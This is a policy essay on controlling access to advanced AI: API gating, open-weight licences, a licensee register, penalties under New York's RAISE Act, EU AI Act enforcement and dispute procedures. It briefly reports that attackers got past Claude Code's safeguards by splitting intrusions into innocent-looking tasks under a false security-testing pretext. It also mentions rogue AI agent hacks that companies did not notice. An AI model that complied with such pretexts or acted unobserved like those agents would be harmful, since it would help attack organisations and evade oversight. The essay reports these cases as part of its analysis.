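A NAIRR award can consist of credits for using a company's model instead of hours on a machine. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that contribute to the pilot.

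Some developers choose who can use a model, or some of its abilities, when they consider it too dangerous for general release, as with OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work and Anthropic's limits on its Mythos models. These users normally get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on servers the developer controls without receiving the model's weights.

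Before opening an account, a developer can check the applicant's identity, employer and purpose. If the purpose is security testing, it can also ask which systems the applicant has permission to attack. Every request carries a key that identifies the account. To bill for use, the developer has to log the account, the time and the amount of text processed. To look for misuse, it can also keep the requests and answers and run classifiers over them.

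Stored text is much richer evidence than a cluster's meter provides, but whether the developer keeps it depends on the contract. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer stores no text. A developer could sensibly refuse those terms for its most dangerous models, because an investigator would otherwise have little more than a list of when the customer used the model and how much.

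In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case of such monitoring on one of its ordinary products, the coding tool Claude Code. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

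The logs let Anthropic reconstruct what had happened, which no electricity meter could have done, but they didn't prevent the first break-ins. Checking customers before admitting them might have helped more, since a phone call to the supposed security company could have revealed that the story was false. Such checks would be less useful against attackers who had stolen a real customer's key.

Shared keys are another weak point. If a licensed company gives one key to 50 analysts, the developer sees a single account and cannot tell which analyst misused it. The developer would then have to suspend all 50 or trust the company to find the culprit. ACCESS and Discoverer both ban shared personal accounts, and developers could copy that rule for restricted models.

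A developer can withdraw access within minutes by disabling a customer's key, or it can block only certain kinds of requests. Either way, the customer keeps what they have already learned. Someone who spent a week finding flaws in a bank's software still has the list, and someone who saved enough of the model's answers may be able to train another model on them.

### Licences on open weights

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes two ways a developer can release a model's weights. In a gated release, approved users receive them under a contract. In an open-weights release, anyone can download them, though a licence may still restrict their use.

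A single leak can turn a gated release of model weights into an open one, even when the admission process works as designed for nearly everyone. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those that people had already saved.

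The open language model BLOOM came out under a Responsible AI License, which bans uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who adapts the model must pass the same restrictions on to the next user. The licence also reserves a right to restrict the model remotely if someone breaks the terms, but this is of very little use for a copy on a computer with no connection to the licensor.

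The licensor can still sue, but it first has to find out about the breach, identify the person responsible, and find a court that has power over that person and will enforce the licence. A company with customers and a reputation has much more reason to worry about a lawsuit than an anonymous user or a foreign army does.

Meta faced this problem in a later breach. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no account to close. Reuters found the project in papers the researchers had published, so someone who kept quiet would probably have escaped notice.

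*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a large-scale study of licence compliance. It traced datasets and models from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's licence dropped the model's restrictive terms. The application's users would then see a permissive licence and might never learn that the restrictions existed.

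The study shows that people who reuse a model often drop its licence restrictions, but it does not measure how often they do what the licences forbid. A careless programmer can omit a clause without putting the model to any forbidden use. The figure also leaves out private users, who publish nothing that researchers could check.

This does not settle whether developers should release weights. Kapoor and colleagues, whom Garrido-Merchán cites, argue that there is still little evidence that open models add much to the most commonly cited risks of misuse. But developers should decide before release whether they could accept every use of the model, because a licence gives them no practical way to reverse the release.

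### A shared register of licensees

A person who loses access to one developer's restricted model can apply for another's, since each developer decides alone whom to admit. A common register could close this gap. Each developer would enter the people and organisations it admits to its restricted models, record any suspension for misuse, and look up every new applicant before granting access.

ACCESS already does something similar for public computing, because each researcher uses one ID across many machines. The government-wide suspension of the researcher who mined bitcoin went further, because it barred funding even from agencies that had never dealt with that person. Developers of restricted models compete with one another and have no common ID for their users.

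Suppose a developer cuts off a security consultant's access to its model after its logs show her probing a hospital network that was not on her list of approved targets. She says the hospital hired her that week and the paperwork was late. The next morning she applies to a second developer, giving her real name and employer and a plausible purpose.

Without a register, the second developer has no reason to refuse her. It could ask whether anyone has suspended her before, and if she lied and the truth came out, it would have grounds to end the contract. A register would let it see the suspension within seconds, but not whether the first developer was right to suspend her.

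Automatic refusal would be simple and often unfair. Suppose a consultant uses five developers' models, and each developer wrongly suspends 1 per cent of its honest users every year. If those mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer wrongly suspends her in a year is:

1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049

If a suspension from any one model shut her out of all five, she would have almost a 5 per cent chance each year of losing them all by mistake. Without the register, a mistaken suspension shuts her out of only one model, and she can keep using the other four.

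A better rule would separate open cases from confirmed ones, much as Discoverer's policy requires the centre to confirm misuse before recording it. An open case would let the second developer delay access to the restricted abilities for a short, fixed period while the consultant produced the hospital's letter. She could use an ordinary model in the meantime. If the hospital denied having hired her, the entry would be marked as confirmed, and every developer on the register would be justified in refusing her.

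American hospitals have used a comparable system for doctors since 1990. They must consult the National Practitioner Data Bank before they let a doctor treat patients, and they must report any disciplinary restriction on a doctor's work that lasts more than 30 days. In 2009 the campaign group Public Citizen found that almost half of hospitals had never reported anyone. One reason it gave was that hospitals kept penalties just short of the 30-day limit.

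AI developers could avoid filing an awkward report in a similar way, for example by letting a suspect customer leave quietly. The data bank covers doctors who resign while under investigation, and a register of licensees would need the same rule. The register should leave out cases where a developer withdraws access for business reasons, such as OpenAI's plan to end access for the coding company Cursor after a change of owner, because these are unrelated to the customer's behavior.

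The register would have to identify people as well as companies, or the consultant could set up a new firm and apply again. Discoverer's policy allows one member's misuse to count against the group's later applications. That is harsh on innocent colleagues, and in the hospital case it would make sense only if her employer had known what she was doing.

It would be safer for a public office to keep the blacklist than for the developers to do so, because a blacklist that competitors run together could breach competition law. The office would not need the consultant's prompts or her clients' names. It could record just her identity, the type of violation, the date and the status of the case, which would be enough for the second developer to know what to ask.

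She could also skip the second application and download an open-weight model, which no lookup would reveal. The register is therefore worth the intrusion only for abilities that open models lack, and whoever runs it would have to remove a restricted model from the scheme once an open model could do the same work.

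## Graduated sanctions and whether they deter

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and increase with the seriousness or repetition of a violation. A developer can disable a customer's key within minutes of catching them misusing a restricted model, but a regulator that catches a developer breaking a register's rules has to work through the penalties the law provides, usually starting with the mildest. Field studies in villages found mixed support for graduated sanctions. Even a small fine was a burden there, but it may have little effect on a firm with billions of dollars in revenue.

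### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the best-known case for graduated sanctions in regulation. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most cases should end. Warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution and suspension of the firm's licence follow in that order, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a firm resists and moves back down when it complies.

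The argument for starting with mild sanctions and escalating is that firms break rules for different reasons, and a regulator usually can't tell at first which reason applies. Some firms have missed a deadline, while others have calculated that cheating is profitable. If the regulator fines everyone at once, cooperative managers become hostile and hand over only what a court orders. If it only ever persuades, the calculating firms exploit it. Starting with a mild step lets the regulator see how each firm responds and decide how to treat it next.

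Graduated sanctions work only if the regulator deals with the same firm repeatedly. They also need a severe top penalty that firms believe the regulator will use, since otherwise firms can ignore the lower steps. But if the only serious penalty is to close a company that hospitals and banks depend on, the regulator will probably do nothing, so it also needs usable penalties in the middle.

### Becker's condition

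The economist Gary Becker approached punishment as a matter of costs and gains in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

To deter a violation, a penalty has to exceed the firm's gain divided by the chance that the firm is caught and penalised. If a violation is worth $1 million and the regulator penalises one violator in four, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. That chance depends on every stage of enforcement. A regulator that notices half of all violations and can prove half of those can penalise only one violator in four.

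A legislature can raise the fine, F, by amending the statute, whereas raising the probability of detection, p, takes inspectors, records and money. Legislatures may therefore be tempted to set enormous fines, even though a firm can't pay more than it has and judges hesitate to ruin a company over a paperwork violation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that heavy penalties for small offences also weaken the deterrent against large ones. If a late statement and a hidden training run both cost $100 million, a firm that has already missed the deadline has nothing more to lose by hiding the run.

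Stigler's point supports penalties that rise with seriousness. Unlike the pyramid, it doesn't support leniency towards a serious first offence. Neither does Becker's formula, because the gain from a first offence is the same as from a later one.

### New York's penalties

Under the registration section of New York law, DIGIT may charge a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current statement. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing. The same daily rate applies to false information that the developer fails to correct, and the developer also owes its unpaid share of the scheme's running costs.

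A full year without filing therefore costs $365,000 in daily penalties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under ten minutes, and one with $500 million in a little over six hours.

The attorney general can ask a court for much more: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. According to the New York State Senate's text, these penalties apply when a large developer

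- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework;
- fails to report a serious incident;
- doesn't follow its own framework.

The list doesn't explicitly mention registration. But a registration statement is arguably a document the developer has to send, and the penalties in the New York State Senate's section on registration apply in addition to any others. On that reading, a first failure to register could cost another $1 million. No court has ruled on the point, since the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

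To apply Becker's condition, start with what a firm gains by staying off the register. Its safety duties apply whether or not it files, but it avoids its share of the running costs until somebody notices. Suppose those costs equal the $10.4 million in the state budget and ten developers split them equally. Each owes $1.04 million a year. A firm that never files saves that amount, and if DIGIT catches it after a year, it pays $1.04 million + $0.365 million = $1.405 million. Filing is the cheaper choice only if:

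p > 1.04 ÷ 1.405 = 0.74

DIGIT would have to catch about three out of four non-filers for the daily fine to deter them. Letting the fine run longer doesn't help, because the saving from not filing grows with it. An additional $1 million penalty from the attorney general would lower the required catch rate to 43 per cent in the first year.

Everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic should be on the register, so p is close to 1 for them and a penalty of $1,000 a day is an adequate reminder. That penalty is too small for the software company in the earlier example, because the state doesn't know about its training run. Staying unregistered also makes it less likely that anyone will ask for the company's safety documents. If the company saves $20 million by skipping the safety work behind those documents, New York's maximum penalty for a first offence is far too low even if p is 1.

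New York's daily rate also fails Stigler's test. A firm that files a false statement faces the same $1,000 a day as one that files nothing, yet the false filer appears on the public list and looks compliant.

New York may have a stronger sanction in an older law. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. A company could easily afford a $3 million penalty, but an order to stop operating a model would deter it much more.

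### The EU's steps and their use so far

The European Union's scale is closer to a full pyramid. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" before it formally requests information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq.

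Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage therefore sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission doesn't have to go through the other steps first, because ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly can itself bring a fine. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the amount of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration.

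Before August 2026 the AI Office could only try to persuade providers. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an official complained in March that larger providers were reluctant to share information, including a training data summary that the law already required. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. OpenAI and Anthropic did brief the Commission on the July hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

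The first formal requests almost certainly date from 24 August 2026, though published accounts differ. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September. Both are too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission announced them on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had posted about the action over the preceding weekend, which probably explains Mondaq's date, since 29 August was a Saturday.

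One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This follows Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, in which a regulator makes formal demands of firms that have ignored informal ones. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and a model provider that ignores one risks a fine.

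In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen said that investigations could follow. Reports up to early December mention no formal investigation or fine.

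That is a reasonable but slow start for a new regulator. The Commission sent its second round of questions 96 days after gaining its powers, and the software company's 87-day training run would have finished by then.

The EU's record also shows that detection is uncertain even when the maximum fine is high. Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, although the prospect of a fine may push it to watch its agents more closely.

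Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It was also one of the groups behind an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, as Uuk reports. The signatories urged the leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market available as further steps after the information requests. The letter's request for the capacity to verify companies' claims, including claims about compute, seems at least as important, because the Commission can already impose large fines but has few ways to detect a false declaration.

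### Proposed federal fines

Several bills in the US Congress would set daily penalties far above New York's. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

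Warner had introduced a separate bill on 21 July, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would set up a federal registry of frontier models. Providers would have to register a model before releasing it and give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it at least 21 days before release. The bill would fine providers at least $100,000 a day for failing to give that access, but it specifies no fine for failing to register.

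The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, combines a public registry of developers with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying (text on congress.wiki).

The table compares these amounts for two companies, one with annual revenue of $500 million and one with $20 billion. The figures are for a single violation, lasting a year if the penalty is charged daily, and use an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

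| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, not registering | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| New York attorney general, first violation | Up to $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York attorney general, each later violation | Up to $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 3.5% | 3% |
| Warner's July bill, no access for the NSA | At least $36.5 million | 7.3% | 0.18% |
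| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $91 million | 18% | 0.46% |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $365 million | 73% | 1.8% |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $365 million | 73% | 1.8% |

A fixed daily fine is 40 times as heavy a burden for the smaller company as for the larger one. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would bring a fine of $365 million. That could ruin the smaller company, but it is less than the EU's maximum of $600 million for the larger one. New York's attorney general would need a first violation and about 200 later ones to reach $600 million in penalties.

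Gains from cheating tend to grow with a company's size too. Suppose skipping safety tests lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra 1 per cent of annual revenue, which is $5 million for the smaller company and $200 million for the larger. The EU's maximum fine would deter the smaller company if p exceeded 29 per cent and the larger one if p exceeded 33 per cent. New York's penalties for a first offence would deter neither, even if detection were certain.

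This is a good argument for basing fines on turnover, as McKernon and colleagues also propose. But it depends on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. If companies expect a tenth of that, even certain detection won't deter them, and they can only guess how large fines will be until the Commission imposes one.

### What is known about fines and behaviour

Evidence from other industries suggests that a first fine can greatly reduce violations. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at an American pulp or paper mill cut the violation rate among mills in that state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined, which had learned that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

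If AI developers behave the same way, one well-publicised fine in Brussels would influence many companies. The comparison is too favourable to AI registries, though, because American mills must regularly measure and report their discharges, which gives regulators a fairly good chance of detecting violations. New York's statute doesn't guarantee that DIGIT will receive a figure for training compute.

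Small fines can backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to treat the extra care as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

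A company could treat a fine of $1,000 a day as the price of not telling the state who owns it. New York's public list makes that somewhat harder, because journalists and customers can see which companies are missing. A company's lawyers are also less likely than a parent to ignore a statutory ban on operating without a statement. But the day-care result is a reason to doubt that any fine, however small, is better than none.

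### Barring unregistered models from the market

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on business customers, who would have to verify that a frontier model is registered before using it. The European chemicals regulation REACH works on a similar principle, known as "no data, no market".

Exclusion from the market affects both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty in Becker's calculation. Any customer who looks up the model can notice a missing entry, so detection is easy. The penalty grows with the company's revenue. If half of a developer's sales go to businesses covered by the ban, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue loses about $27 million a day, and one with $500 million loses about $685,000. The registrar doesn't have to calculate a fine or prove intent. The developer can end its losses by filing, so the sanction is fairly mild for one that simply forgot.

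China already relies more on stopping services than on fines. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators may issue a warning or order a correction. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they may suspend the service. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms also allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is less than New York would impose for three weeks of noncompliance.

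The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. The campaign targeted products without the required filing, among others, but the total doesn't count them separately, so it can't show how often a missing filing leads to a penalty.

Companies that distribute software can enforce such a rule too. In August 2023, shortly before China's generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese app store and told developers that they needed permits. Apple had a strong reason to comply because it wanted to protect its own position in China. A regulator that holds a few large distributors responsible needs to watch far fewer firms than one that checks every business customer.

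Exclusion has no effect on a model its developer uses only internally, because there are no customers to turn away. It also works poorly when customers don't know which model they are using. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a supplier that sends requests to another company's model and changes provider every few months. The hospital could comply only if the supplier named the model and told it about each change.

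If a developer with thousands of customers lets its registry entry lapse, an immediate ban would also harm customers such as hospitals and banks. The registrar would be reluctant to enforce the ban, and the developer would know it. A better rule would forbid new contracts at once but give existing customers time to switch. The developer would lose new business immediately, and its customers would have a good reason to press it to file.

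Customers can check that a model is registered, but not whether its entry is accurate. If a developer declares only a third of the compute it used, the model still appears in the registry and sales continue. To punish false declarations as well as failures to register, the registrar would need the power to suspend false entries. That power would make the registry more like a licensing scheme, and developers would need a quick way to contest a suspension.

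### Cutting off compute

A compute provider can stop a training run directly. In the example, the software company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day. If the state discovers the run on day 40, New York's daily penalties will total $40,000, and the company will have spent $192 million on chips. The company would respond much faster to a suspended account than to the fine.

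The provider would lose $4.8 million a day, so a law would have to require it to act on an official order and protect it from breach-of-contract claims. Other providers would need to know about the order, or the company could take its latest saved weights elsewhere and continue.

When a developer owns its data centres, the state has no separate company it can instruct to stop a run. A court could order the developer to stop, but someone with access to its logs would then have to check that it had complied. Cutting off the electricity would stop the run and everything else in the building, including services that the public uses. This sanction is therefore weakest against the companies that own the most compute.

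### When the first offence does the damage

Graduated sanctions depend on the regulator getting another chance if a mild sanction fails, which holds for late paperwork but not for stolen or openly released model weights. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticized the pyramid on this ground in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that the regulator may have to go straight to a higher step when a risk is potentially catastrophic. Braithwaite also treats starting at the base as a presumption that a serious case can override.

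One reply is that the first step can be a halt instead of a small fine. A halt prevents further harm while the regulator finds out what happened, and it needn't imply guilt. Training is well suited to this because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can resume a paused run with little lost work.

This answers much of the objection, but a halt isn't mild. Stopping the example run for three days would waste $14.4 million in chip rental, as much as New York's daily penalty would total in 39 years. A regulator that acts on early suspicion will also often be wrong, since only about 15 per cent of the alarms from a fairly good monitoring system were true in the earlier calculation.

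A halt is worth ordering if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the cost of stopping honest companies:

q × H > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that the alarm is true, H is the expected harm that halting a real violator would prevent, and C is the cost of halting an honest company. With q at 0.15 and C at $14.4 million, a halt is justified only if H exceeds about $82 million. New York's act counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. To justify a halt over damage of $1 billion, the regulator would need to believe that the hidden run had at least an 8 per cent chance of causing it and that a halt would prevent it.

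If a second, independent check raises q to 0.77, H has to exceed only about $4.3 million, and a chance of about 0.4 per cent is enough. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, and the calculation leaves out deaths. But it suggests asking for invoices and logs first when the company can answer within a day, and halting the run at once if the company refuses or the records are inconsistent. The halt should lapse after a few days unless the regulator produces better evidence, and a fine can wait until there is proof.

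A sanction's timing matters as much as its size. The EU's power to restrict a model's availability comes too late if the harm occurs during training or internal use. Even halting training can't recover weights that someone has already stolen.

Warner's July bill would require a form of halt as a first step. Before suing a provider that released a model without giving the NSA access, the attorney general would have to give the provider seven days to fix the violation. The provider could do so only by withdrawing the model from the market and giving it to the agency for testing. The daily fines are for providers that fail to do this.

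That order makes sense for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, other people will have copied them long before the seven days are up. The 21 days before release are a much better time for a halt, but the bill lets nobody extend that period if the agency finds something alarming.

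## Settling disputes over registration, access and penalties

Companies will contest many fines and halts, and some will argue that they never had to register. Some of them will be right, because at the alarm rates assumed earlier, a monitoring system flags about ten honest sites along with two violators.

A registry produces five main kinds of dispute. The table shows who decides each one now.

| Dispute | European Union | New York |
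|---|---|---|
| Does the duty cover this model or firm? | The Commission, then the EU courts | DIGIT, then the state courts |
| What may stay secret? | The Commission, after the owner has had a chance to object | The developer, for documents it publishes; the statute exempts most reports to DIGIT from disclosure |
| Was a statement false? | The Commission | DIGIT, for registration statements; a court, for claims about catastrophic risk |
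| Is the penalty fair? | The Commission, then the EU courts | DIGIT after a hearing, or a court if the attorney general sues |
| Was a user wrongly refused or removed? | The cluster's operator or the model's developer | The cluster's operator or the model's developer |

In most of these disputes, whoever made the accusation also makes the first decision.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

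A provider whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that the model is an exception. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* requires the provider to give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics. For example, if a training run went badly and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations performed no better than older ones trained with a tenth as much, test results showing this would be a reasonable argument.

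Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission rejects a provider's arguments if it finds them too weak, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Passing the threshold creates a presumption of risk, so a cautious provider would assume that the extra safety duties apply while it waits.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask for a reassessment of a model the Commission itself designated, but only after six months and with new evidence. Developers often replace a model within a year, so a mistaken designation could last for much of the model's commercial life.

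A provider that still disagrees has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Similar disputes under other EU laws have taken from eight months to more than two years in the General Court. Zalando, a German online retailer, sued in June 2023 over the Commission's decision to classify it as a very large platform, and lost in September 2025. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, sued in November 2023 over its classification as a digital "gatekeeper" and lost in July 2024 under a faster procedure. Even the faster case took almost three times as long as the software company's 87-day training run.

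### Whose compute counts after fine-tuning

New York's threshold is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another trains it further. Suppose a laboratory releases the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. An insurance company with offices in New York and revenue of $3 billion downloads them and adds 2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $28 million in chip rental at the earlier price. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company performed more than 10^26.

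The New York State Senate's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". It doesn't require one company to have done both, so the insurer's model seems to qualify. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the insurer has used only a fifth of that amount.

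DIGIT could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes the original run, so the insurer would have to register. Under the insurer's reading, nobody would have to register a model that is plainly above the threshold.

The insurer's reading makes more sense if the laboratory has already used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the insurer adds only 2 × 10^24. Under that reading, the laboratory has to register if its revenue is high enough, but the insurer doesn't. DIGIT's reading would require every company with revenue above $500 million to register after even slightly adjusting such a model. The legislature probably didn't intend to put hundreds of banks and retailers on a list of frontier developers.

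The insurer has the better argument based on the wording, since the definition of a developer depends on how much compute "the person" used. But that reading leaves a gap that a company could exploit by stopping just short of 10^26 and letting a customer finish the training.

The EU has a clearer rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, so the insurer would not become the provider. The laboratory would still have duties, because its model is far above the EU's lower threshold. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set out how it intends to apply the act.

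Copying the one-third rule would not close New York's gap. A better rule would require whichever company's training takes the model past 10^26 to register. The insurer would then have to register if the laboratory had stopped at 9 × 10^25, but not if the laboratory had already passed the threshold. This would work only if the insurer could find out how much compute the laboratory had used, and New York does not require developers to publish that figure. The legislature would probably have to make the change, since an agency's rule can't extend a statute's definition.

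In the meantime, the insurer could ask DIGIT for a declaratory ruling. New York's administrative law allows agencies to issue these rulings on whether a statute applies to particular facts. Asking for one would be much cheaper than waiting for a penalty and contesting it.

### New York's undefined "large frontier model"

A drafting problem in section 1428 could help a company contest a penalty even if it has no good argument about compute. The New York State Senate's text forbids a "large frontier developer" to develop a "frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and the act defines both terms. But the penalty clause applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without one, and the act doesn't define "large frontier model".

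Suppose DIGIT discovers the software company's run of 3 × 10^26 operations and begins proceedings. The company could argue that a "large frontier model" must be larger than an ordinary frontier model, that the act specifies no size, and that courts should interpret penalties narrowly. DIGIT would answer that the phrase means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

DIGIT's interpretation is more convincing. The clause penalises the lack of a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosure only from large frontier developers. Under the company's reading, nobody could apply the daily penalty, because nobody could tell which models the duty covered. But New York's courts usually give an agency little deference on the plain meaning of a statute, so DIGIT can't settle the matter just by announcing its view.

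The clause has another drafting error. The duty applies to models developed "in whole or in part" in New York, but the penalty mentions only those developed "in part" there. Read literally, the clause would impose the daily fine on a company that did a tenth of its work in New York but not on one that did all of it there. A court is very unlikely to accept that reading.

These arguments would help only a company that had filed nothing, because the parts of the clause on false information and unpaid costs don't use the undefined term. The attorney general's power to sue over missing documents doesn't use it either, so the main risk is delay. The legislature could prevent that by replacing a few words before the first case arises, and the RAISE Act 2.0 would be a convenient bill for the change.

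### Secrets, false statements and fines

New York largely lets developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it has removed, and keep the full version for five years. The act gives the public no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general could argue that a heavily redacted document doesn't comply with the act, but would first need some reason to suspect that the missing material mattered.

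The EU has a procedure for disputes over confidentiality once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, and treat the claim as invalid if the company doesn't. If the Commission intends to disclose information despite a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the information so that the company has time to go to court.

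A provider accused of a violation can see the documents the Commission relies on, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, and they can't share its contents with their client. In a dispute over training compute, these outside advisers might have to interpret a cloud company's logs without asking the engineers who ran the job.

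Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. A draft had set the minimum at 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding evidence in annexes, which is enough for a careful argument about a single training run. The rules don't provide for an oral hearing like the one in EU competition cases. If the provider goes to court, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

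The Commission can reopen a case it has dropped, for example if the provider gave it misleading information. It generally has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case pauses it.

In New York, an official of the Department of Financial Services would normally preside over DIGIT's hearing on a daily penalty, so the same department would bring the case and decide it. The company would then have four months to challenge the decision in state court, but the court would mainly review whether substantial evidence supported the decision rather than rehear the case.

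A company has more protection when the attorney general enforces the law, because she has to sue and prove the violation before a court can impose a penalty. A company that made a false statement about catastrophic risk also has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The registration section has no such defence, but its daily penalty is for failing to correct false information, so a company that forgot to list a 6 per cent owner could avoid most of the cost by correcting the entry promptly.

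### Researchers who lose their accounts

Disputes on public clusters usually involve much less money, but a doctoral student who loses access a month before a thesis deadline can't wait for a court. The operator that suspended the account normally hears the complaint first, and some operators have very broad powers. Empire AI, for example, has the right to end access without notice.

US rules on federal funding, which cover cases like that of the researcher who mined bitcoin, offer more protection. An agency can suspend someone from federal awards immediately if it has adequate evidence and needs to protect the public interest. The person then has 30 days to contest the suspension. It normally can't last more than 12 months unless the government starts further proceedings.

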